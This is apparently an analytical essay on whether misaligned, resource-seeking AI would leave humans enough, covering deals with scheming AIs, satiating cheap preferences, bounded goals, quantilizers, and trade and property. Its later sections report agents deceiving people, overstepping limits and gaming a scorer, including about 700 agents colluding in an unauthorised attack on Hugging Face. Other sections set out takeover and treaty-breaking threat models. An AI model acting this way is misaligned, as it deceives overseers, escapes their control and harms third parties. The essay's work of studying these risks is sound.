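Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates this with two fictional AI systems. The earlier one, CoCo-Q, is misaligned but never sees a good enough opportunity to take over, so nobody finds out. Its more capable successor goes into use in December 2028, which eventually leads to a takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have exposed the problem in time. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes such deals as a third line of defence, for when training and monitoring have both failed, but notes that researchers disagree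 about how coherent AI systems' goals are. A system without stable goals might not keep a deal it had accepted.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Forethought's newsletter, is that failed rebellions by weak AIs would at least warn people, while an AI that rebels only when it can't lose gives no warning. The reply was that an AI which revealed its misalignment for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That is true if the AI accepts the payment, but if it preferred to wait, people would see a long record of good behaviour from a system whose chances of a successful rebellion kept improving.

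### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Risk-averse AIs would always want a little more money, but some AI preferences might be possible to satisfy completely. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that developers should satisfy them. For instance, training might leave an AI wanting high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it those scores for almost nothing. If they refuse, the AI has a reason to cheat and, eventually, perhaps to take control of the grading.

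Mallen compares such desires to hunger. Evolution gave people a strong desire for food, which is compatible with being a good person. But almost anyone who could eat only by stealing would steal, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without it. Satisfying an AI's desires might also improve its work. If the desire for a high score makes it hide mistakes in research that humans can't easily check, satisfying that desire could leave it free to help.

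His method for finding the right payment uses the same comparison as the 5% offer:

1. Take a typical task and fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for an AI that developers catch misbehaving.
2. Choose a high probability U, such as 99%.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble. With probability U, the gamble gives it whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, and otherwise it gets the neutral outcome.
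4. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. Repeat this for other tasks, then pay S in normal use whenever the AI appears to cooperate.

If the neutral outcome has a value of zero, S is now worth U times as much as the best inexpensive thing the AI could get. An AI with only such desires should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds U times its confidence that developers will pay. If U is 99% and its confidence is 90%, its chance of success would need to exceed about 89%.

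Developers have to run these experiments honestly, so the experiments can't measure some preferences. If an AI wants developers to store a copy of it permanently, they can't repeatedly offer and withdraw this to learn what the AI would give up for it. They would have to rely on what the AI says about hypothetical cases.

Mallen tried a simple version on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He offered it a sure $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing a task well, or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. In one attempt it reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it declined to choose. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The trial was tiny, and in the first attempt he accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. He suspects that a model might also deny such preferences because it expects developers to disapprove of them. He considers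 finding out what AIs want the largest obstacle to the proposal.

The method doesn't protect against ambitions the AI hides, and satisfying its other desires could make these worse. Mallen describes an AI whose motivation is 90% desires that are easy to satisfy and 10% a wish for power. Once developers have satisfied the 90%, the wish for power is most of what remains to guide its behaviour. Rulers have a similar problem, since people who hate a regime have more time to organise against it when they aren't hungry. A hostile comment under the essay said that such arrangements have ended badly in the past. Mallen answers that developers would stop satisfying the AI's other desires if they caught it, which should make it more careful than an AI that only wanted power.

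People who commented on Mallen's draft disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would stop trying. Some thought it almost certainly would, while others saw no reason why it should. A small extra reward for good work might be enough to keep it working. If not, developers could train it to work hard despite the guaranteed reward, but Mallen worries that this would teach it to want more than that reward provides, so it would no longer be easy to satisfy. He thinks the proposal is most promising for early systems that mostly want to help and are too weak to take over, particularly when they do safety research that people struggle to check.

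## Whether a limited goal limits an AI's use of resources

Giving an AI what it wants protects humans only if the AI then stops acquiring resources. A limited goal, which a finite amount of resources can satisfy completely, may not ensure this. The AI might never be certain that it had succeeded, and so keep acquiring resources. It might have another goal without a limit, or build a machine that had one. Some writers also doubt that training would produce limited goals, or that companies would keep an AI that had them.

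### Checking and guarding

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain it has succeeded, because it could have miscounted or its memory of making them could be false. Another count would make success slightly more certain, and a bigger computer would allow better checks, so the AI always has something to gain by building more. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the chapter, describes the same problem for an AI that wants only ten paperclips.

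An AI could also keep protecting what it had achieved. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. It might gather matter to fight off aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

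Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a similar argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* about an AI that learns its goal from rewards. Suppose a person presses a button whenever the AI does something good. The good deed and the button press always come together, so no observation can rule out that the press itself is the goal. The AI therefore has a reason to take control of the button. Even if its reward has a maximum, it can always make getting that maximum a little more likely, so it would keep using resources to stop anyone from taking the button back.

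How far an AI would go depends on what each extra precaution adds. Suppose it has finished its task and posts one guard, a machine that runs on a kilowatt. This leaves a 1% chance that something destroys the result. Each time the AI doubles the number of guards, the remaining risk halves, so the nth doubling reduces the risk by:

0.01 / 2ⁿ

This is always above zero, so an AI with nothing else at stake never stops. After 78 doublings, its guards would use about three-quarters of the Sun's output.

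Now suppose that each doubling has a small chance, c, of ruining the result, because construction can go wrong or provoke somebody. The AI then makes the nth doubling only if:

0.01 / 2ⁿ > c

| Chance that a doubling ruins the result | Doublings before the AI stops | Power used by the guards |
|---|---|---|
| None | It never stops | Everything within reach |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 53 | 9 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 50 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
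| One in a trillion | 33 | 9 × 10¹² watts, less than the world uses now |
| One in a million | 13 | 8 × 10⁶ watts, enough for several thousand homes |

A one-in-a-million disadvantage to expanding would thus keep the AI harmless, at least in its use of energy. Disadvantages of that size are easy to imagine, since every new machine could malfunction and energy used for guards is not available for the AI's other goals. But the disadvantage has to last. If the main danger of expanding is that humans will resist, an AI that has already defeated them can expand with almost no disadvantage.

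Some doubts also give an AI no reason to act. If its memory might be false, ten thousand recounts that rely on that memory don't make the AI any more certain. A bigger computer helps only if it provides independent evidence.

A deadline would limit guarding more reliably. If an AI has to make a million paperclips by Friday and doesn't value anything that happens to them later, it has no reason to guard them after Friday. It could still expand before then, but industry that doubles every year grows by only a little over 1% in a week. A goal of making the paperclips as soon as possible has no such cut-off, because the AI could keep checking forever that it had made them. An AI that wants a million paperclips every year is a harder case because it would always have a factory to protect, although it wouldn't risk next year's paperclips to recount this year's.

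An AI that discounts the future would also have less reason to spend resources guarding against distant threats. If it values everything 0.01% less for each year it has to wait, an alien attack in a million years has less than 10⁻⁴³ of the weight of the same attack today, so it would justify hardly any guards now. However, an AI that discounts the future would also lose more by slowing its industry to keep the Earth livable, so discounting could make the early years more dangerous.

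### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that a single open-ended goal among thousands would keep an AI seeking more resources. They think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one is hard or impossible to satisfy. If 100 goals each had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one was open-ended.

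The goals may not be independent, though. If training taught an AI either to stop when a task was finished or never to stop, that habit might apply to all 100 goals, making them all limited or all open-ended.

The argument also assumes that the AI adds up how well it is doing on each goal. Suppose it instead judged its success by whichever goal was going worst:

V = min(A, B)

If A can't exceed 1, neither can V, even if B has no upper limit. Once A reached 1 and B was at least 1, more resources would not increase V. Similarly, if a person judges a holiday by its worst day, making the best day better doesn't improve the holiday. Nobody knows how a trained AI would combine its goals, so Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that it would add them, but they need a reason to expect this.

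Some open-ended goals don't threaten humans. Yudkowsky and Soares give the human wish to keep making the world better as an example of an insatiable preference. Someone with that wish could always use more money, but he wouldn't take his neighbour's food to get it, because that would make the world worse. An open-ended goal threatens humans only if the land and sunlight that humans use would help the AI pursue it, and the goal gives the AI no reason to leave those resources alone. Many goals meet both conditions, including making paperclips.

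A goal that can be fully satisfied can also require enormous resources. An AI that needed only one galaxy might take ours, and leaving the other galaxies alone would not make humans any safer.

### Agents that settle for good enough

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any result that meets some threshold, while a maximiser looks for the best result it can get. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thought satisficers could be just as dangerous as maximisers. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he describes a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips. A 90% chance of having made ten is enough to meet that threshold.

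This satisficer could work out a complicated plan for making paperclips, or it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the planning to the maximiser. A maximiser can be expected to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position, so the rewrite is also good enough. For an AI that can edit its own code, the rewrite might also take less work than the planning. In the essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky compares this to a very lazy person who can build hard-working genies, and for whom building them might take the least effort.

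A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example in which the rewrite is the only way to reach the target. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, he offers her ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects:

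½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

As a maximiser, she would hold out for the ten and expect:

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

So Sally has to become a maximiser before the toss. Another commenter replied that she could instead choose her whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine, without rewriting anything. Armstrong thought this helped his case, because an agent that planned this way would often already behave like a maximiser.

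Other commenters objected to how he had defined the agent. Because its threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips, it would accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ of them, which is ten on average. An agent that valued only the first nine paperclips would find that gamble almost worthless and prefer to make nine for certain. It would also have no reason to put a maximiser in charge, since a maximiser might take the gamble. But this agent is itself a maximiser with a bounded goal, so it might keep counting its nine paperclips forever to become more certain that it has them.

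One commenter proposed a goal that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal would have a reason not to build a runaway paperclip maximiser, because it would overshoot the range. But the agent could still build a machine that would do anything to keep the number within the range.

A satisficer might also avoid conquest because humans would resist. It could reach its threshold more reliably by making a modest request that humans are likely to grant. This reasoning holds only while humans are strong enough to make conquest risky, and if the AI's threshold is very high, modest requests may not be enough to reach it.

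A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it chooses. If asking politely and building a maximiser are both good enough, it might do either. Armstrong's argument gives a reason to fear satisficers, but his conclusion that they are about as dangerous as maximisers follows only if building a maximiser is the easier plan. He returned to the problem in March 2015 with three posts in the LessWrong forum's list *Satisficer*. One is *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, and the other two are about defining and creating a limited satisficer.

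### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in 2015. She was worried about systems like an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts from a collection of plans that are mostly safe, such as those human traders would come up with. It ranks them by expected profit, then picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

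If q is 1%, each plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was among the human traders, and the quantilizer never picks any of the others. So for any kind of dangerous plan:

chance that the quantilizer picks it ≤ (chance that a human trader picks it) / q

If one human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of crashing it. A maximiser would certainly crash the market if that paid best. The limit also applies to plans for seizing power stations or building a maximiser, if the human traders would rarely choose them.

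The protection weakens with repetition. If the quantilizer made 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a crash, it would have a 63% chance of causing at least one. The protection also weakens as tasks become harder. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding the cure. At that setting, the formula no longer rules out a dangerous plan that one human in a million would choose.

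Cohen and colleagues consider quantilization, risk aversion and *myopia* (caring only about the near future) as ways to stop an AI from taking over its own reward, and they have concerns about all three. For quantilizers, the arithmetic above is a serious concern in itself, because people most want very capable AI for problems that human plans rarely solve.

### Whether training favours unlimited goals

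Yudkowsky thinks unlimited goals are simpler because each limit is an extra piece of machinery. He gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. Someone could build a version that let its opponent take a pawn or two when its win was certain, but that version would not be simpler. A general search for winning moves already makes the program tenacious, so the programmer would have to add the leniency.

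Yudkowsky makes the same point about OpenAI's o1, the model that worked around a fault in its security test. OpenAI had trained it on difficult questions by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another approach, and he argues that these habits will grow stronger as companies train AI systems on harder problems.

The chess engine Stockfish is tenacious, but it is a poor example of an AI with unlimited goals. It will contest a pawn until the last move, but it stops when the game is over, and it never tries to get a faster computer because its search covers only the chessboard. Yudkowsky expects an AI with a model of the whole world to behave differently because it could find many more ways to win, though an AI could think about the whole world without having a goal that extends beyond the game.

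Training may also limit a model's goals without anyone adding those limits deliberately. A model that has to finish each exercise within a fixed amount of computing, and gets no reward for anything after the exercise ends, might learn goals that end with the task. Or it might learn a more general goal, such as getting high scores, that produces the same behaviour in training. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the model could affect its scores outside the exercise. Knowing which goal is shorter to write down isn't enough to tell which one training would produce first.

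### What companies pay for

Even if developers could train an easygoing AI, Yudkowsky expects them to replace it with a more profitable one. Companies advertise AI that will cure cancer and ageing, and he doubts that an AI could solve such problems without being tenacious. If OpenAI settled for something less, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. He thinks only an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence could prevent this.

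Companies have a reason to want persistent AIs, but less reason to want AIs that use a lot of resources, because computing is expensive. A customer who asks for a report won't be pleased if the AI spends a hundred times the agreed budget checking the spelling, and an AI that broke into other people's computers would expose its owner to lawsuits. The most profitable AI might be one that never gives up on a hard problem but uses resources sparingly.

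Commercial pressure encourages an AI to be frugal only with resources its owner has to pay for. An AI that secretly used a stranger's computers would look cheaper to its owner than one that rented computers, at least until the stranger noticed. Customers also can't easily tell whether an AI has solved a problem or only made it look solved, so some of the persistence they pay for may go into making problems look solved.

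### How AI agents behave now

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined whether AI models could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of AI agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in those months. METR judged that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly resistant to removal. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice.

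According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, mostly to finish the tasks or seem to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Yudkowsky would probably not find this reassuring, because he argues that you can't infer that your unambitious friend would turn down the universe if nobody has ever offered it to him.

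A much larger incident followed in July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

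Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the hidden text, but they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not make this check.

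This is close to the paperclip recount. Each agent had the limited goal of getting a passing score on one task, but was unsure whether its answer would count. To become more certain, hundreds of agents spent days on research and attacked another company. Their behavior also resembles what Cohen and colleagues predicted, since the agents worked on the process that gave out the score instead of the task it was meant to measure.

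The attack is weaker evidence of a desire for resources. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that some agents joined the attack to get shared infrastructure or credentials, but that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. One agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, whereas an agent that valued computers for their own sake would have had good reason to continue. However, it may just have run out of its computing budget.

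Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass one task. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, notes that agents often tried to make the whole group more capable when this did not help with their own task. Some risked failing their own task so that others could learn something. She considers the incident more than halfway between the cheating seen six months earlier and a full AI takeover. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete the task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits most of the agents' conduct, but it doesn't explain why some risked failing their own task to help others learn.

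The agents' reasoning also bears on the reply that a small disincentive would stop an AI from endlessly checking. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board quickly joined in anyway. So an AI can know that an action is wrong without this being a strong enough disincentive to stop it. OpenAI called the main model involved "highly-persistent", which supports Yudkowsky's claim that developers build such systems, though OpenAI was only using this one internally.

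Nobody knows when the agents would have considered their work finished. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

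An agent that persists at a task could still start to seek resources for their own sake if it came to value the means as an end. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested something similar with agents that managed simulated investments, with goals that included making profits and keeping emissions low. In some runs, the agents first pursued an instrumental goal and then had to switch to their assigned goal. The longer they had spent on the instrumental goal, the more their stated goals at the end differed from the assigned one, and some agents described a mixture of the two.

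The experiment measured older models' statements and actions in a simulation, and a model that has lost track of its instructions hasn't necessarily acquired a lasting goal. But an AI with a limited goal might spend months gathering computers before it started on the goal. A more direct test would be to give an agent a limited task that required many borrowed computers and see whether it returned them when it finished.

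## Whether trade or property would protect human holdings

An AI that keeps acquiring resources could buy them instead of seizing them. It could pay people for their land or their work, and people could spend the money on food and energy. Some economists think humans could still earn a good living this way even if AI systems were better than them at everything. Others expect wages to fall too low to live on, but hope that people who own land or shares would live well on the income.

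### What comparative advantage proves

The usual argument for trade with AIs is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In the essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
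| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hotdogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes only hotdogs, 45 of them. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hotdogs it wanted, and both work less than they would without trade.

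The calculation leaves out what Sylvanians need in order to work. Suppose each cook needs a kitchen, and Freedonia has plenty of idle cooks but no spare kitchens. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, in which it could make fewer than two hotdogs. If its own cooks took over Sylvania's kitchens for the same 45 hours, they could make 75 hotdogs. An AI that can copy itself would probably run short of land and energy long before it ran short of workers, so it would be in Freedonia's position.

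Comparative advantage doesn't prove that trading beats taking. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of America, where the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants could make for them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusion from their regional model, in which an agent trades only if it gains more by trading than by taking.

The law also can't show that people could live on what they earned, because it assumes that both parties survive whatever happens.

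### Ants, and computers with better things to do

Some writers, including J. Storrs Hall (2007) and Mark Waser (2008), have argued roughly that cooperation is useful for so many goals that a capable AI would tend to favour it. A partner may have skills that the AI lacks, and cooperating avoids using resources on conflict. But these benefits give an AI no reason to cooperate with those who can neither help nor hurt it.

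People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, replies that ants could do plenty of useful work for us. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

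In the simplest trade Grace describes, which requires no skill, ants that understood the offer could leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey. Humans could likewise offer to move out of an AI's way. But nobody would pay ants more to leave than it costs to get rid of them, and insecticide is cheap. Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us, but adds that this needn't happen as soon as AIs become powerful.

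In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith gives a stronger reason to expect that AIs would keep paying for human work. In his example, the same computing power can produce either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth only $200. Using the computer as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the computer does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith argues that building more computers wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find even more valuable things for them to do.

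His argument requires a shortage that limits AIs but not humans. A shortage of computer chips would do this, but a shortage of energy wouldn't, because humans need energy too. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that the real economic danger was AI using up the land and energy that people live on. He favoured laws to limit how much data centres can take.

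Smith thinks chips may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. That is good evidence about an industry that humans run, but an AI that could design and build its own factories might remove most of the bottlenecks other than energy.

### Horses and the price of upkeep

When motor cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed. Smith notes that horse feed was getting cheaper at the time. But stables took up city land and horses took up people's time, and owners found more profitable uses for both.

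Horses didn't die out. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that total spending on horses has gone up and down without approaching zero. But most owners in rich countries now keep horses for sport or pleasure, so the animals' survival depends more on people liking them than on the value of their work.

A human worker could also become unable to earn enough to live on. Suppose she needs 240 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heating and everything else, a little more than the average American uses now. A machine could do her day's work with 24 kilowatt-hours, but chips are scarce, so hiring it costs another $108 a day. Employers won't pay her more than the machine would cost them, so if energy costs more than 50 cents a kilowatt-hour, her wage won't buy the energy she needs.

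| Price of a kilowatt-hour | Her highest possible daily wage | Her daily upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $110.40 | $24 | $86.40 |
| $0.50 | $120 | $120 | $0 |
| $1 | $132 | $240 | −$108 |

The price of a kilowatt-hour would reach $1 if AIs could earn that much by using it for something else. She could still find work then, but her wage, though higher than before, would pay for only 55% of her upkeep.

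At the lower prices, the scarcity of chips keeps her wage above her upkeep, as Smith argues. But suppose anyone with enough energy could easily make chips, and building and maintaining the machine took 76 kilowatt-hours for each day of use. The machine would then need a total of 100 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with her 240. Her wage would cover at most 42% of her upkeep, whatever the price of energy.

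Smith accepts that markets can leave people without enough food, and mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which farming for export is thought to have made worse. He expects most governments to limit or tax AI's use of energy before people starve, but governments could do this only if they still had power over the AIs.

### Models with a fixed supply of land or energy

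*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Robin Hanson, 2001) presents an early formal economic model of this problem. It assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any human job and that their price will keep halving every two years. In the model, wages rise at first, because a machine that does one job well makes the remaining jobs more valuable. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

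In Hanson's model, output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. By the model's figures, wages would fall to about 3% of their starting level in ten years, while the economy grew about 90-fold. People who lived on a fixed share of the world's capital would become much richer, but people who lived on wages might not be able to feed themselves. Hanson didn't include land explicitly, but he assumed that doubling all the inputs he counted would less than double output, which is the effect a shortage of land would have.

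In Hanson's model, wages can keep rising if people insist that humans perform certain services. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religion as possible examples. But the customers would mostly be other humans. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to buy these services, so the jobs would move money between humans without bringing in any from the machines.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a model with a fixed supply of land, in which output is:

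Y = A × Fᵃ × T¹⁻ᵃ

Here A is the level of technology, T is the amount of land, and F combines machines and human workers. If each machine can do exactly what one person does, F is simply the number of both. Under competition, a worker earns aY/F and a hectare of land earns (1 − a)Y/T. Dividing the first by the second gives the amount of land that one wage can rent:

a/(1 − a) × T/F

If machines made the workforce a thousand times larger, a wage would rent a thousandth as much land, however advanced the technology was. Better technology could still help by growing more food on each hectare, but yields would have to rise as fast as the workforce for a wage to buy as much food as before.

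This could happen in a booming economy. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if land earns 5% of all income, full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold. With the same land share and no change in technology, a thousandfold increase in the number of workers would lower wages by less than a third when measured in manufactured goods. Rents would rise about 700-fold, so workers could afford manufactured goods but might not be able to afford the land needed to grow their food.

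Wages can also fall when land isn't scarce. Workers are more productive with good equipment, but investors may stop buying it if robots earn a higher return. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people. Doubling the efficiency of robots then cuts wages by 29%, unless workers become more productive in some other way.

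In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful result. He assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In his model, a worker whose job a computer can do earns the value of the computing power she saves. Total wages can't fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

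In Restrepo's basic model, each unit of computing power becomes less valuable as computers multiply, until its value reaches a floor. This conflicts with Smith's claim that the value of a computer's time would keep rising without limit. In the model, wages therefore level off unless technology keeps improving, and their share of total income falls towards zero. With Restrepo's figures for the power of human brains and the computing power that might eventually exist, that share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

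The zone without AI protects workers only if they can get land and energy for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about wages fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that humans own the land just as they own their labour. But this would not help workers who own no land, or anyone if AIs take the land.

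Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects a shortage of land or energy to eventually outweigh the effect of better technology on wages, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers pushes wages down to the cost of running an AI. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

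The talk summarised in Korinek's *The economics of transformative AI* also predicts that wages will probably rise until automation reaches a certain level, then suddenly collapse. If so, decades of rising wages would be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

### Living as owners

Unlike horses, humans can own land, power stations and shares in companies that run AIs. As Caplan explains Hanson's forecast in *What the Future Holds*, humans and robots would both earn very low wages, but humans would live well because they would also own land, capital and huge numbers of robots.

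Owning what you need protects you from rising prices. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one automated good and one asset in fixed supply, such as land. A person with m in money and E units of the asset, at a price of p, has wealth of m + pE. Suppose that she needs e units to live on. After setting those aside, she has:

m + p(E − e)

A rise in land prices can't ruin someone who owns at least as much land as she needs, but a high enough price will ruin someone who owns less. The paper also finds that a fixed stock of computers continues to earn its owners a rent only while the amount of computing it can deliver limits the rest of the economy, so shares in a chip company might be a less reliable protection than land.

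Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are optimistic about most people's chances. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work as soon as possible. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants do most of the work. Citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and can retire at 50 on pensions of more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider this risk small in rich democracies because governments there already redistribute a lot of income.

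However, Qatar's citizens, not its migrant workers, control the police and army. In a fully automated economy, AIs would also do the work of police officers and soldiers, so human owners would have to rely on their AI workforce for protection against that same workforce.

Ordinary property law also leaves gaps. A farmer might own a field and still lose the sunlight on it, because no title deed covers light that a Dyson swarm intercepts near the Sun. English law can stop a neighbour from blocking a window that has had light for 20 years, but that right applies to buildings, not fields. Waste heat from factories could also ruin the field, unless the law let the farmer stop them. And if AIs could own property, they might buy up farmland at prices its owners gladly accepted, leaving people who rented land or bought their food without enough to eat.

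### Why an AI would respect ownership

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that they have something to lose in a conflict with humans. An AI that humans can switch off whenever they like has little reason to avoid conflict, and humans who know this have a reason to attack first. If the AI can keep what it earns, both sides can gain from a long series of small deals that a war would end.

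How well trade protects human holdings depends on how much the AI gains from it. Legal rights let humans sell to AIs but don't ensure that humans have anything AIs want to buy. If trade with humans brings an AI t units a year forever, and it discounts the future at a rate of d, the trade is worth t/d to it. At a discount rate of 5%, one unit a year is worth 20, so the AI would attack only if it expected to gain more than that. If it learned to do almost everything itself and earned only 0.01 units a year from humans, it would attack for any expected gain above 0.2.

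AIs might also respect human property because they would need property law among themselves. An AI that saw others seize a farmer's land might conclude that its own power station could be next. Similarly, rich societies protect the savings of retired people, even though younger people could easily take them.

But young people expect to grow old, many of them love their parents, and pensioners vote. AIs would not expect to become human. They could also easily tell humans and AIs apart, so they might agree to take property only from humans without making one another fear that their own would be next. Groups of people have often protected their members' property rights while denying such rights to outsiders.

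### Settlements and bargaining power

Matthew Barnett has also argued that an AI with goals unlike ours would probably negotiate with humans rather than fight them, since war is wasteful whether or not the two sides share values. In theories of war that assume rational parties, wars happen mostly because the sides misjudge each other's strength, can't divide what they are fighting over, or can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

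An AI could reduce uncertainty about its capabilities by demonstrating them, although a demonstration might be dangerous or reveal its plans. Energy and land are easy to divide, but trust is much harder to establish because the AI would probably keep getting stronger after it signed an agreement.

To avoid a war with humans, an AI with a linear goal, meaning one that values each extra unit of resources equally, would concede at most its total resources times the chance that humans would stop it, ignoring any damage from the war. Suppose its resources double every year while that chance falls by three-quarters. The most it would concede then halves every year, and if humans need five units to live, it eventually falls below that amount.

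| Years from now | AI's resources | Humans' chance of stopping it | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.01% | 0.3 |

An agreement made today could give humans enough to live on, but within two years the AI would do better by breaking it. If humans lost power more slowly, with their chance of stopping the AI only halving each year, the AI would always be willing to concede ten units, because it would have more to lose each year as its wealth grew. So a settlement could last even as humans became weaker, provided the AI's wealth grew at least as fast as human power declined.

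In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota and other Sioux. An army expedition found gold there six years later, miners moved in, and in 1877 the government took the land. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. The treaty kept some legal force for more than a century, but only because the stronger side had courts willing to rule against it. Humans could not count on such a court to rule against an AI, and probably nobody else would punish the AI for breaking its word, unless it hoped to trade with distant civilisations that cared how it treated us.

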